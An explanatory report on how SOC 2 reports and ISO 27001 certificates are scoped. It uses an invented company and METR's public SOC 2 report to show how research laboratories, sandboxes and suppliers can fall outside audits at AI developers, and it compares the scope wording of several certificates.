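# How companies choose the scope of SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, and what that leaves out at AI developers

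## What SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates are

Technology companies show SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates to customers who want to know how the companies protect information. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on the controls over a system that the company uses to serve customers. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, and a control is any policy, procedure or technical measure that reduces a risk, such as a rule that a manager approves every new account on a database. An ISO 27001 certificate is a statement by an auditing firm (a certification body) that a company's information security management system, or ISMS, meets the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. The ISMS is the set of policies, processes and controls that the company uses to manage the security of its information. Neither document has to cover the whole company. The company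 chooses which part the auditor examines, and the auditor's conclusion applies only to that part.

That limit matters at AI developers, where employees may work with powerful models that no customer can use yet. Outsiders want to know whether the company restricts and records that use. A developer can offer a certificate as evidence, but even a careful audit of a public chat service provides no evidence about a research laboratory that the company left out of the audit.

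### Where the two schemes came from

SOC 2 descends from Statement on Auditing Standards no. 70 (SAS 70), a 1992 American standard used in financial audits. When an insurer hires an outside firm to process claims, the firm's figures end up in the insurer's accounts, so the insurer's auditor needs evidence about the firm's controls. Under SAS 70, the firm could hire one accountant to report on its controls instead of having every customer's auditor visit. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Replacing SAS 70* (2010), many accountants went on to use the standard for subjects it didn't cover, such as the privacy of customers' data. People also came to believe that a company could be "SAS 70 certified", although no such certification existed. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which issues these standards, replaced SAS 70 with two new standards on financial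 reporting. In 2011 it introduced SOC 2 for security, privacy and related matters.

*What drives organisations to seek accreditation?* (Ezingeard and Birchall) traces ISO 27001 to a code of practice that the UK's Department of Trade and Industry began in 1993 with Shell, several major banks and other companies. The code became the British Standard BS 7799 in 1995 and an international standard in 2000. A second part, BS 7799-2, contained the requirements for certification, and ISO/IEC 27001 replaced it in 2005. By 2024, more than 500,000 organizations had received certificates, according to *Celebrating the outreach of information security management standards* (Humphries, 2024).

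Ezingeard and Birchall also asked 18 British companies, 16 of them certified under BS 7799-2, why they had adopted the standard. Ten named competitive advantage as a main motive, and only one named regulation. At one company, employees displayed the certificate on their business cards and in email signatures. The sample was small, and the researchers chose it partly for convenience, but the answers are consistent with a market in which companies pay for their own audits and show the results to customers.

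### The SOC 2 report

A company that wants a SOC 2 report hires a certified public accountant (CPA), who works under the AICPA's standards. According to the AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the report contains management's description of the system, management's written assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls are good enough to meet the company's commitments to its customers, and the CPA's opinion on whether management is right.

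In a SOC 2 report, as in a financial audit, an "opinion" is a professional judgment that gives reasonable but not absolute assurance about management's claims. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, says SOC 2 gives the same level of assurance as a financial audit, but stresses in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that it is "not a certification". Pawlicki's reason is that two companies' examinations can differ in subject and criteria, so a shared certification would suggest that both had done the same thing. Welsh explains in *Can you fail a SOC 2 examination?* that a company cannot fail one, but the auditor can modify or qualify the opinion. A company may therefore truthfully claim to have a SOC 2 report even if the auditor found fault with its controls, and a customer has to read the report to find out.

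SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the description of the system is accurate on one date and whether the controls would meet the criteria if they worked. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated effectively over a period, and lists the tests and their results. For example, if a company requires a manager to approve every new database account, a Type 1 auditor checks that the rule exists and is well designed. A Type 2 auditor might also pick some of the accounts opened during the period and look for the approvals. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether a company actually records what its employees do, because a company can have a sound plan for keeping logs and still be missing months of them.

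Management chooses the type, and for Type 2 it also chooses the period. When SOC 2 was new, the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) noted that there was no generally accepted minimum, though the period had to be long enough for the auditor to form an opinion. Practice has since settled somewhat, and arc42's *SOC 2*, a reference page for software architects, gives three months as the minimum and six to twelve months as typical. The report contains no finding about the weeks after the period ended, which is one reason Pawlicki recommends a new examination every year.

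The public normally can't read a SOC 2 report, because the auditor ordinarily restricts it to people who know enough about the system to understand it. A glossary that the AICPA (2022) attached to a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission lists the likely readers as customers, prospective customers, business partners, the accountants who serve them, and regulators who understand how customers might use the system.

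The SOC 3 report is for everyone else, and a company may post it on its website. It contains management's assertion that the controls were effective, a short description of the system and the accountant's opinion, but not the detailed account of controls and tests. Withum's *SOC 2 vs SOC 3 Compliance* explains that the accountant must carry out the steps of a SOC 2 examination before issuing a SOC 3 report. The 2011 article in the Journal of Accountancy warned that in many cases a SOC 3 report would not contain enough information for its readers' needs, and it mentioned that a company might prefer one because it did not want to give details of its controls.

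All of this assumes that a competent accountant did the work. In 2026 Pawlicki described software vendors that had allegedly promised favorable opinions in advance and drafted boilerplate reports, which CPAs then signed without performing an examination. The AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* page has a notice that the institute is looking into anonymous allegations about one such vendor. Pawlicki thinks most companies hire credible firms. CPAs must also follow ethics rules, and other accountants review their work. But a reader who sees only a badge on a website cannot tell whether a CPA actually performed an examination.

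### The ISO 27001 certificate

The ISO scheme involves more parties. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the standard with the International Electrotechnical Commission, but certification bodies audit companies and issue the certificates. Accreditation bodies check that certification bodies are competent. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO cautions that a certification body without it may still be reputable. As with SOC 2, the company chooses and pays its auditor. Anyone who doubts a certificate from an accredited body can look it up in IAF CertSearch, an international database, or ask the body that issued it.

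A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, sets rules for certification bodies. *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a summary by the International Accreditation Service (IAS), an accreditation body, describes the process. The company applies and states the scope it wants. The certification body reviews the application and accepts or declines it. If it accepts, it audits the company in two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents, collect information about its sites and processes, and judge whether it is ready for the main audit. In stage 2, they go on site to check whether the company has put its management system into practice and whether the system works. They interview staff, watch processes and inspect records, but only a sample of them. Their report must include a disclaimer about the sampling and a conclusion on whether the scope is appropriate.

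People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to certify the company. They must first confirm that it has fixed any major nonconformity (a serious failure to meet the standard) and has a plan for the minor ones. If the certification body cannot verify that a major one has been fixed within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

The certification decision starts a three-year cycle. The certification body carries out surveillance audits in the first and second years, and the first must take place within twelve months of the decision. In the third year it carries out a recertification audit before the certificate expires, and a new cycle begins. Some certification bodies issued certificates for one year at a time, partly to make sure that clients paid for the next audit. European Accreditation's *Question 51.7 Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification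 Cycle* (2026) rejected this practice and required the certificate to show when the three-year cycle ends. A certificate that expires in two years may therefore depend on a surveillance audit that has not happened yet.

An ISO 27001 certificate gives a reader less detail than a SOC 2 report. It is a short public statement that a management system conforms to the standard, with a line on what the system covers. The certification body also writes a full audit report, but companies display the certificate. A customer can see in a SOC 2 Type 2 report which individual controls failed a test, but can learn little from the certificate alone about how the company met the standard.

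### The three choices

Fennel Systems, an invented company, sells a service that transcribes its customers' phone calls. It also has a research laboratory, where staff develop the next transcription model, and an office network with email, payroll and employees' laptops. The transcription service runs on a cloud provider's servers.

Fennel first chooses what the auditor will examine. SOC 2 gives it considerable freedom, because the examination generally covers a system that provides services rather than the whole company. The AICPA's definition of a service organization includes a "segment of an organization". Hicks and Dettloff (2025), in *Upgrading and refining your SOC 2 report*, advise clients of the accounting firm Crowe that they need not include every product. They add that the focus is typically on the production systems that deliver the service and hold customers' data, not on other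 internal systems and tools. Following that advice, Fennel would include the transcription service and leave out the laboratory and most of the office network.

For ISO 27001, Fennel would apply with a scope of its choosing, which could be the transcription service alone or all three parts of the firm. A company could also choose a broader examination than a SOC 2 report on one product. The AICPA's separate SOC for Cybersecurity examination normally covers the whole organization's security program, and anyone may read the resulting report.

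Fennel's second choice is which of the AICPA's trust services criteria the auditor will judge its controls against in the SOC 2 examination. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. Hicks and Dettloff treat security as compulsory and the other four as optional, and they note that each added category raises the cost. Pawlicki says more loosely that a report can cover any combination of the five. Fennel might choose security and availability and omit confidentiality, even though its customers' calls contain secrets.

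The criteria describe outcomes rather than prescribe controls, so Fennel also decides which of its controls to present. Hicks and Dettloff note that a company may prefer a narrower set of controls for its first examination, but warn that customers may grow suspicious of a report that seems designed to secure a clean result. Under ISO 27001, a company cannot exclude any of the requirements in clauses 4 to 10, which govern how it runs its ISMS, but it may leave out controls from the standard's reference list if it justifies the omission (ISO/IEC, 2022).

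The last choice is how to treat suppliers. Fennel's service depends on the cloud provider's locks, guards and network equipment, and a SOC 2 report can cover these by one of two methods. Under the inclusive method, Fennel describes the provider's relevant controls and the auditor examines them too. Under the carve-out method, Fennel leaves them out and assumes that they work, but it still has to identify what the provider does, which types of controls it expects there and how it monitors those controls. Most SOC 2 reports use the carve-out method, according to Sensiba's *SOC 2 Scope*, a guide from another accounting firm. An applicant for ISO 27001 likewise has to identify the outsourced processes that affect its conformity, and the certification body considers outsourcing when it sets the length of the audit. If Fennel carves out its cloud provider, a customer who wants evidence about the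 data center will have to look in the provider's own reports, for which the provider has made the same three choices.

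## How a company draws the boundary in a SOC 2 system description

Fennel would record all three choices in its system description, the part of a SOC 2 report that management writes. That part must follow nine description criteria that the AICPA issued in 2018 as DC section 200.

| Criterion | What the company must describe |
|---|---|
| DC 1 | The types of services it provides |
| DC 2 | Its principal service commitments and system requirements |
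| DC 3 | The components of the system: infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data |
| DC 4 | Significant incidents: what happened, when, how far the effects reached and how the company dealt with them |
| DC 5 | The trust services criteria that apply, and the company's controls for meeting them |
| DC 6 | Any controls that the company expects its customers to operate |
| DC 7 | Any suppliers whose controls the system depends on, and whether the report includes those controls or carves them out |
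| DC 8 | Any trust services criterion that is not relevant to the system, and why |
| DC 9 | In a Type 2 report, significant changes to the system during the period |

The nine description criteria don't specify which of its services a company should describe; they apply once it has chosen one. *Demystify SOC 2* (2023), a guide from the accounting firm Moss Adams, notes that the AICPA also prescribes no format, so the company can arrange the material as it likes as long as the description meets the criteria.

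SOC 2 reports usually circulate in private, so outsiders rarely see how an organization applies these criteria to tools for AI research. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* is an exception, because METR has put it on its website even though it contains the usual clause restricting who may use it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit with about 30 staff that develops methods for judging whether AI models could cause catastrophes by acting on their own. The accounting firm Insight Assurance issued the report on December 16, 2025. It is a Type 1 report, as of August 1, 2025.

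### The service and the promises about it

The company begins by naming the service. METR named the "Production Inspect Action Platform", which its researchers use to test AI models. Inspect is an open-source framework for such tests, created by the UK AI Security Institute. A researcher submits a test, and the platform runs it in an isolated environment, connects it to the AI provider's model, stores the logs and scores the results. According to the description, METR operates the platform only internally.

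That makes it an unusual subject for a SOC 2 report, which normally covers a service that a company provides to customers. But AI developers and other research partners give METR confidential information, and METR's examples include the performance, identity and even existence of unreleased models. These partners have much the same reason to want an audit as a customer that sends its phone calls to Fennel. An organization can therefore get a SOC 2 report on an internal research tool, at least when outsiders rely on it. An AI developer could seek a report on its own research platform too, but the likely obstacle is that nobody outside the company uses that platform or has received any promises about it.

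The company must also describe its service commitments and system requirements, which companies did not have to state before the 2018 criteria. Service commitments are promises to users, made for example in contracts, service level agreements and privacy policies. Plante Moran, another accounting firm, gives securing customers' data and keeping a system available around the clock as examples. System requirements are the specifications the system must meet for the company to keep its promises and obey the law. According to Plante Moran, the auditor evaluates the company's controls against both the commitments and the requirements.

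Criterion CC6.3 of the trust services criteria requires a company to grant, change and remove access to data and software according to people's roles and responsibilities, "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, those objectives are the company's service commitments and system requirements. Suppose Fennel has promised that only employees who need a recording can listen to it. The auditor checks whether Fennel's access rules are good enough to keep that promise. But if Fennel has promised nothing about which employees may use its unreleased transcription model, and no law or contract covers the matter, the auditor has no benchmark for judging the access rules for that model. This could be true even if the model ran on the same servers as the recordings.

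METR lists six security commitments: to limit users to the information their role requires, detect intrusions, scan for vulnerabilities and run penetration tests (simulated attacks), manage security incidents, encrypt customers' data, and follow rules on keeping and disposing of data. The first is the most relevant to concerns about employees' access to powerful models. The platform groups models into tiers, grants access to them by role, and keeps an audit log.

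METR describes the commitments on the list as "established internally", so a partner would have to compare them with its own contract to see whether they match what it was told. The promised penetration tests cover only the production environment.

Companies used to cover this part of the description briefly, sometimes by referring readers to their published terms, but the AICPA's 2022 guidance discourages that. According to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), the description should give readers a reasonable understanding of the scope, the IT environment and the related controls, and a reference to a description published elsewhere is often not enough.

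### The five components

With the service and the promises settled, the company lists what it uses to provide the service, under the five headings of DC 3.

Infrastructure means the physical and virtual equipment, such as servers, storage and networks. METR rents nearly all of its infrastructure from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and a table in the description lists the AWS products it uses for computing, storage, databases, logging and permissions. METR also keeps an inventory of its virtual machines and its employees' computers.

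Software means the applications and the programs that support them. An outsider can see from this part of the description how far the audit went into the research tools. METR includes the evaluation runners, which carry out the tests, and a model proxy called Middleman, which passes requests from the tests to AI models. It also includes the deployment pipelines, which install new code on the platform, and secrets management, which stores passwords and keys. A narrower description could have left out the pipelines and secrets management as background services, even though anyone who controls the pipelines can change what the platform does, and anyone who has the keys can pose as a legitimate user.

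The model proxy is the component most relevant to AI developers because it resembles their internal model endpoints. Staff send requests through it to models that may be unreleased. METR's example shows that an auditor can examine the access rules for such a system under the SOC 2 criteria, without a special standard for AI.

"People" means everyone who runs, secures or uses the system. METR lists its entire staff by function, from research and engineering to policy and office administration. A large developer would have to be more selective, because most of its employees may have nothing to do with the audited product.

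Procedures are the manual and automated routines. METR reviews access rights every quarter and removes a departing employee's access within three days. Someone other than the author must approve each software change, and the change leaves a permanent record. METR applies critical security patches within three days and others within seven.

Data means the information that the system uses or produces. METR sorts its data into four classes, including a separate one for research partners' secrets, "collaborator data". It has protected these secrets with code names, separation of information within teams, short retention periods and encryption, and it requires employees to take confidentiality training.

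### "Production" and "directly"

The five lists describe what the company uses, but the auditor's opinion extends only as far as the boundary. METR drew its boundary in two ways. The overview specifically excludes non-production accounts and developer sandboxes, where engineers try things out. A later paragraph gives a general rule. The boundary includes the infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data that are necessary for the services and "directly support" them, and excludes anything that supports them only indirectly.

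The named exclusions depend on the word "production", which at most software companies means the live system that customers use rather than the copies on which engineers develop and test. For customers, the crucial difference is that the live system holds their data, so Hicks and Dettloff's advice to concentrate a SOC 2 report on production systems makes sense for such a company.

The distinction between production and non-production is less clear in a research organization, where experiments are the work itself and one run in a sandbox may use the same powerful model as one run on the official platform. If a researcher at an organization with METR's boundary ran a test in an account that the organization had labeled non-production, the audit would not cover it, even if the same researcher had used the same model and much the same code in production. An AI developer that drew its boundary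 this way could exclude a great deal, since it may reserve the word "production" for the computers that serve the public.

The word "directly" leaves the company still more room to decide what falls inside the boundary. METR included its deployment pipeline, although one could argue that the pipeline supports the service only indirectly because it never runs an evaluation. The status of Google Workspace, used for email, and Slack, used for internal messages, is less clear. The description's software table lists both among the tools used to build, support and secure the platform, but the general rule puts them outside the boundary if they don't support model evaluations directly. A partner that wanted to know whether the audit covered a Slack conversation about its unreleased model would have to ask METR.

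The description has a similar uncertainty about timing. Among the changes after August 1, 2025, METR lists a move to Inspect Action as its primary internal service, replacing an older system called Vivaria. The overview of the audited platform mentions Vivaria only as the name of a database. The entry suggests that on the date of the audit, METR's researchers may still have done much of their work on a system that was not the main subject of the description. Research tools change quickly and a Type 1 report describes a single day, so a sound audit could have covered a platform that was only beginning to replace the older one.

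Insight Assurance warns that the description serves the common needs of a broad range of users and may omit things that a particular reader considers important. A partner concerned mainly about the sandboxes would at least learn from METR's description that they exist and that the audit left them out. A vaguer description might not have mentioned them.

### The choice of categories

The company also has to choose which of the five categories of criteria to apply, and the usual advice is to match them to its commitments. For example, a company that guarantees customers a certain uptime would add availability. The categories differ greatly in size. In *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, an article for the compliance software company Secureframe, Fitzgerald (2026) counts 61 criteria in the current set: 33 for security, 18 for privacy, five for processing integrity, three for availability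 and two for confidentiality.

METR chose only the security category. It left out confidentiality, even though it holds other people's secrets and the category would have added only two criteria. The omission may make little practical difference, because the controls METR lists under the security criteria already restrict confidential data to authorized staff, encrypt it, and remove it when a customer leaves. But the auditor gave no opinion on the confidentiality criteria, and the six listed commitments include no specific promise to keep a partner's unreleased model secret.

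METR's platform scores AI models, and people outside the organization read the results. The SOC 2 report contains evidence about who could get into the platform, but because it omits processing integrity, it gives no opinion on whether the platform calculates the scores correctly. Someone who saw only "SOC 2" beside an evaluation might easily assume that the auditor had checked the scoring.

A company can also declare a criterion irrelevant within a category it has chosen, but DC 8 requires it to give the reason, so readers can see the omission and judge the explanation. DC section 200 does not require a company to explain why it left out an entire category.

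### Suppliers and customers

METR carved out Amazon, so Insight Assurance did not examine the two types of control that the description assumes Amazon operates: physical security at the data centers and the destruction of old hardware. Insight Assurance concluded that METR's controls would achieve the commitments if they operated effectively and if Amazon operated the controls assumed of it. METR reviews Amazon's own SOC 2 report once a year and monitors the service in its daily work.

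Two assumed controls seem few for a platform that depends on Amazon for computing, databases, logs and permissions. METR decides who gets which permissions, but Amazon's software enforces those decisions. Another passage in the description makes Amazon responsible for "designing and configuring" the architecture of METR's system within AWS. That would be a far larger duty than guarding buildings, but the list of assumed controls omits it. A careful partner would ask which passage describes the actual division of labor.

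A company must also decide which suppliers need this treatment. The AICPA calls them subservice organizations, meaning suppliers whose controls the company needs in order to meet its own commitments. METR put only AWS in that group. It lists Auth0 (which manages identities and logins), OpenAI, and Hugging Face (from which it obtains models and datasets) as software. A company has to spell out the controls it expects from a supplier only if that supplier is a subservice organization, so readers learn less about the others. Some failures at Auth0 might let an intruder log in as a researcher. METR may have a good reason to treat Auth0 as an ordinary vendor, but its software table gives only the service's function.

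Customers can have duties too. Fennel's customers open accounts for their own employees, so Fennel might assume that they also close an account when someone leaves. If a customer forgets, a former employee can go on reading transcripts even if all of Fennel's controls work as intended. DC 6 therefore requires Fennel to tell customers what it expects of them. A developer that sells access to its models would probably include a similar item about keeping access keys secret.

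METR states that it can meet its commitments without any such controls. That is plausible, since only METR's staff operate the platform and METR opens and closes the accounts itself. It also makes the report easier to interpret, because a partner doesn't have to check whether it has its own controls in place before relying on the conclusion.

### When an excluded system connects to an included one

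Systems outside the audit boundary can still be connected to systems inside it. Suppose that Fennel's audit covers the transcription service but not the research laboratory. A researcher wants to try the next model on real calls, so she copies the customer database password into a script on a laboratory computer. The auditor correctly finds that Fennel keeps the password in a secure vault, reviews access every quarter and logs every query. But an intruder who breaks into the laboratory computer can read the script and open the database with a valid password. Fennel's log will record the query, but it will look like ordinary work.

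A shared network has a similar effect. If the laboratory's computers can reach the production servers, an intruder on one of those computers has already passed the outer firewall. The audited system's controls for encrypting and deleting recordings also do not apply to copies outside it, such as a thousand calls the researcher has saved on her laboratory computer.

The AICPA's criteria partly address this problem. CC6.6 requires protection against threats from outside the system's boundaries, which should include threats from a company's own excluded systems as well as from strangers on the internet. Under that criterion, METR lists encrypted connections for remote access, intrusion detection, and firewalls whose rules it reviews at least once a year. It also segments its network to protect customers' data, keeps development and testing logically separate from production, and limits the platform's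 web pages to authorized users on its private network. The AICPA's 2022 guidance addresses credentials more directly and, according to EY, encourages companies to consider every type of access, including the service accounts that programs use to log in.

These controls can keep an unauthorized sandbox out of the platform, but they are less useful against one that has a valid key. The auditor considered how METR stores its keys because METR included secrets management in the scope, but had no obvious reason to search the sandboxes for copies because METR excluded them. A Type 1 examination also does not establish that the separation worked in practice.

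Some of a company's controls can also cover work on systems outside the report's scope. METR runs background checks on new employees, trains all staff in security and manages their devices centrally. Those controls apply to an engineer working in a sandbox as much as to one working on the platform. The quarterly access reviews and continuous vulnerability scans, however, cover only in-scope systems. An outsider who wants to know about an excluded system has to go through the list of controls and work out which ones apply to it, which is possible with METR's report because the full text is public.

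An incident outside the boundary may never appear in the description. DC 4 covers incidents that resulted from ineffective controls or led to a significant failure to meet the service commitments and system requirements. Plante Moran advises companies to disclose only those with a material impact, such as incidents they had to make public or that led to sanctions. If a thief took Fennel's unreleased model from the laboratory and touched no customer data, Fennel could reasonably conclude that it had broken no promise to its customers. It would then have no duty under DC 4 to mention the theft in its SOC 2 report, even though the theft might be the most important event of the year for someone concerned about the security of powerful models.

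### The proposed revisions of 2026

Companies still write their descriptions under the 2018 criteria. The AICPA's 2022 revision changed the guidance but none of the criteria, and Fitzgerald records no further update until October 2026, when the AICPA proposed a new set of trust services criteria. According to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026), the draft has new material on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation (tricking a model with crafted input), data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and training data management. The AICPA will take comments until January 15, 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to examinations that start on or after December 31, 2027, and companies may adopt them earlier.

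The proposal would cut the number of criteria from 61 to 50 and keep the five categories, but it would probably have little effect on where companies draw the boundary. The material on AI consists of "points of focus", which are characteristics that an auditor may consider when judging whether controls meet a criterion. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company does not have to satisfy each of the current ones, and Fitzgerald expects the same of the new ones. The points of focus also concern the controls over a system that the company has already defined. An AI developer with a SOC 2 report on its public chat service could expect more questions about prompt manipulation in that service, but the points of focus that Umesh and Fitzgerald describe would not require it to add its research cluster.

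Suppliers may get closer attention under two new points of focus that Fitzgerald describes. One concerns how a company assesses its subservice organizations, whether it includes their controls or carves them out. The other concerns third-party components, including AI models, programming interfaces and plugins as well as ordinary software. An organization in METR's position would then have more reason to explain how it evaluates the models it gets from OpenAI and Hugging Face, even if it still treated those companies as ordinary vendors.

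A separate draft, which revises the description criteria, would be more likely to change what companies disclose about boundaries. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reported on November 17 that the institute was seeking comments on the draft. Six days earlier, Fitzgerald advised companies to check their descriptions against the new criteria once the details were out. The draft is still a proposal, so it does not yet require anyone to disclose more about a boundary.

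The accounting firm KPMG has offered its clients a session on what AI means for system descriptions, with an agenda that includes when a company's use of AI is relevant to the system, the service commitments and the system requirements. The existing criteria already cover some uses of AI. If Fennel began to use an outside company's AI model to summarize its customers' calls, DC 3 would require Fennel to describe the model, because it would be part of what Fennel uses to provide the service. The AICPA is also developing assurance on AI outside SOC 2. It has joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer a certification that deals with the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

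## How the scope of an ISO 27001 certificate is set and worded

An AI developer could include a research laboratory more easily in an ISO 27001 certificate than in a SOC 2 report, because an ISMS doesn't need outside users. It can cover whichever people, systems and information the company wants to manage. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, write that the scope can range from one local office to an entire corporation, and that a company may hold separate certificates for different branches or units. A developer could therefore certify only its research cluster or only its public products, and in either case truthfully advertise an ISO 27001 certificate.

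### What clause 4.3 requires

Clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 27001:2022, which is only a few lines long, requires a company to determine the boundaries of its ISMS and where it applies. The company must consider the internal and external issues that affect the ISMS, the requirements of interested parties, and the interfaces and dependencies between its own activities and those "performed by other organizations". It must keep a written record of the scope but does not have to publish it.

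Issues are circumstances that could help or hinder the company in protecting information. Two of Fennel's might be that it relies on a single cloud provider and that competitors would like a copy of its next transcription model. The competitors' interest would be a reason to include the laboratory in the ISMS, but Fennel could consider it and still certify only the transcription service.

Interested parties are people and organizations with a stake in the company's security. *Documenting your scope*, a template from Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) for companies that deliver its programs, lists regulators, customers, employees, shareholders, suppliers and the media as examples. This group is wider than the users to whom a company makes service commitments under SOC 2. An AI developer could include a government that worries the developer's models will be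 stolen, and could bring its research cluster into scope for that reason. But the developer decides which parties are relevant and, under clause 4.2, which of their requirements the ISMS will address.

ISO 27001 does not list systems that every company must include. *How to Scope Your ISO 27001 Certification*, a guide from the certification body Schellman, links the variety of scope statements to this flexibility, which lets each company fit the requirements to its own needs, aims and processes.

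A customer can set conditions on scope that clause 4.3 doesn't. DEWR accepts that a company may leave out a business area if the area isn't needed to deliver services, doesn't handle sensitive data related to them and has no potential to access that data. Fennel's laboratory would fail this test, because a researcher there can open the customer database with a copied password. DEWR also advises companies to include every system that connects to the in-scope network, because such systems may introduce vulnerabilities to the whole network. To follow that advice, Fennel would have to include the laboratory or disconnect it. A certification body may object to an unsound boundary, but a reader of the certificate can't assume that the company applied DEWR's conditions or similar ones.

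### When a product depends on a team outside the scope

Advisera's *Interfaces and dependencies* gives simple definitions of the two terms in the clause. An interface is a point where the ISMS meets what lies outside it, such as a public web page. A dependency is a relation that something needs in order to work. For example, a data center depends on a communications provider to make its systems available.

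The "other organizations" in the clause can include a company's own teams, because in ISO's vocabulary an organization can be part of a company. If Fennel certifies only its transcription business, its laboratory and central IT team count as other organizations, much like the cloud provider.

Suppose Fennel's engineers reach the in-scope transcription service through a single sign-on system run by the central IT team, which is out of scope. The transcription business can't ignore the team, which could lock everyone out or leave an account open after someone resigns. It would first record the dependency and assess what could go wrong. It could then make a written agreement with the IT team, for example that the team will close a departing employee's account within a day and report any break-in. It would then have to check that the team does so, perhaps by comparing the open accounts with the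 current staff list every month. An auditor could examine the agreement and the monthly checks, but would have little reason to look at the IT team's other work, such as securing the laboratory's computers.

DEWR's advice on suppliers fits this case too. A company should make assumptions only about things outside its control, and it can't assume that a service provider is secure without obtaining assurance, for instance from a security report. A team in the same company is unlikely to have such a report, so Fennel would need to collect the evidence itself.

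Human resources is a common interface of this kind. According to Coalfire's *Key scoping factors when pursuing ISO 27001 cert*, the department may not work directly with critical systems, but it onboards new employees, helps with security training and disciplines people who break the rules. Fennel would probably follow the same procedures for laboratory staff, so part of what an auditor sees at this interface would also apply to the laboratory. Coalfire also treats sales as an interface, because sales staff have to describe the scope correctly to customers. They may unintentionally imply that the whole company conforms to ISO 27001 when the certificate covers only some functions or locations.

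An auditor would learn much less about the laboratory from the interface where it hands over its models. When the laboratory finishes a model, it sends a file to the transcription business, which might verify that nobody has altered the file and test the model before release. Those controls protect the service from the laboratory's mistakes, but they don't protect the copy that stays in the laboratory. A thief could take an unreleased model from there, or an employee could use it without permission, without going through the interface.

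### The wording of four certificates

A scope document that follows DEWR's template can fill a couple of pages and include an organization chart, floor plans and a network diagram. A certificate reduces this to a few sentences, so small differences in wording matter to a reader who sees only the certificate. Certificates for IBM, Microsoft, Bluescape and OneTrust show how much the wording varies.

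IBM's corporate certificate is the broadest of the four. Bureau Veritas (2026) certified the ISMS behind IBM's software, infrastructure, consulting, support, "research, and internal corporate IT functions" worldwide, from development to operation. Research is therefore within the ISMS, and office systems such as email very probably are too. It is less certain that a test network is included, because development is in scope and developers need somewhere to test, but the certificate doesn't mention test environments. It also doesn't specify whether "research" means every IBM laboratory, or which controls apply in any of them. A company selects controls according to its own assessment of the risks, so a laboratory within the ISMS can still have looser rules than those for customers' data.

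Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024) for Microsoft covered Azure, Dynamics 365 and other online services, "including their development, operations, and infrastructure". It expired on June 17, 2026, so it is evidence only of how Microsoft worded its scope at the time. The certificate lists the services individually over many pages and marks whether each was in scope in the ordinary Azure cloud, the separate Azure Government cloud or both. Azure OpenAI Service, through which customers use OpenAI's models, was in scope only in the ordinary cloud. So was Azure Singularity, Microsoft's system for scheduling the training and running of AI models across data centers. The certificate therefore shows that the ISMS covered at least some infrastructure for training AI.

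Other entries on the list are easy to misread. Azure DevTest Labs is a product that customers use to set up their own test machines, so listing it did not bring Microsoft's test networks into scope. Some of those networks may have been in scope anyway, as part of the development of the listed services, but a reader can't tell which. A research laboratory that did not help develop any of those services would probably have been out of scope. The list also includes Microsoft Intune, which companies use to manage their employees' devices. This means Microsoft's operation of Intune as a service was in scope, but it doesn't establish that the laptops of Microsoft's own office staff were.

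Bluescape sells software for online collaboration. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for Bluescape is "limited to" the ISMS for configuring, managing, supporting and delivering one product, the Bluescape Enterprise platform. A laboratory working on an unrelated product would clearly be outside the scope. The listed activities do not include development, which appears on both IBM's and Microsoft's certificates, so a reader can't be sure the scope covers a network where engineers test the next version of the same platform. But a further sentence adds Bluescape's personnel, applications, tools and data "used in business execution and internal processes". That probably covers email and other office systems, and it might cover a test network if Bluescape regards testing as an internal process.

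Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for OneTrust, which sells privacy and compliance software, sets two boundaries, one technical and one departmental. The technical boundary covers whatever makes certain products available to customers within "hosted production accounts" at Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services. This suggests that test accounts are out of scope, as they were at METR, but the certificate does not explicitly exclude them.

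OneTrust's certificate lists Research & Development among the departments in scope, along with administration, marketing, professional services and sales. But it covers only the teams "affecting the IMS", the integrated management system through which OneTrust manages security and privacy. Engineers are presumably in scope while they build the certified products, but it is unclear whether experiments unrelated to those products are covered. It is also unclear whether office systems are covered, because the scope includes administrative staff but the certificate mentions no email or payroll system.

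Companies can also describe a scope by geography or by department. According to Sugue (2026), in *DigiCert wins ISO 27001 certification for security systems*, DigiCert's new certificate covers operations in 11 countries and a remote workforce. It applies only to particular services, such as issuing the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Queen Mary University of London's *Scope of ISO 27001 project* limits the scope to the managed information systems that one department, IT Services, provides to the university. It adds examples for staff, including a developer who modifies the student records system on a laptop that IT Services manages and who must follow ten policies. A university-owned server that a biologist bought and set up in a laboratory would presumably be outside the scope. A short example like the developer's can be more useful to a reader than the formal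 scope statement because it connects the scope to a real job and machine.

### Sites, dates and exclusions

The scope statement is the most important part of a certificate, but the other details can help a reader to interpret it.

| | IBM | Microsoft | Bluescape | OneTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First certified | November 13, 2015 | November 29, 2011 | November 6, 2019 | February 27, 2018 |
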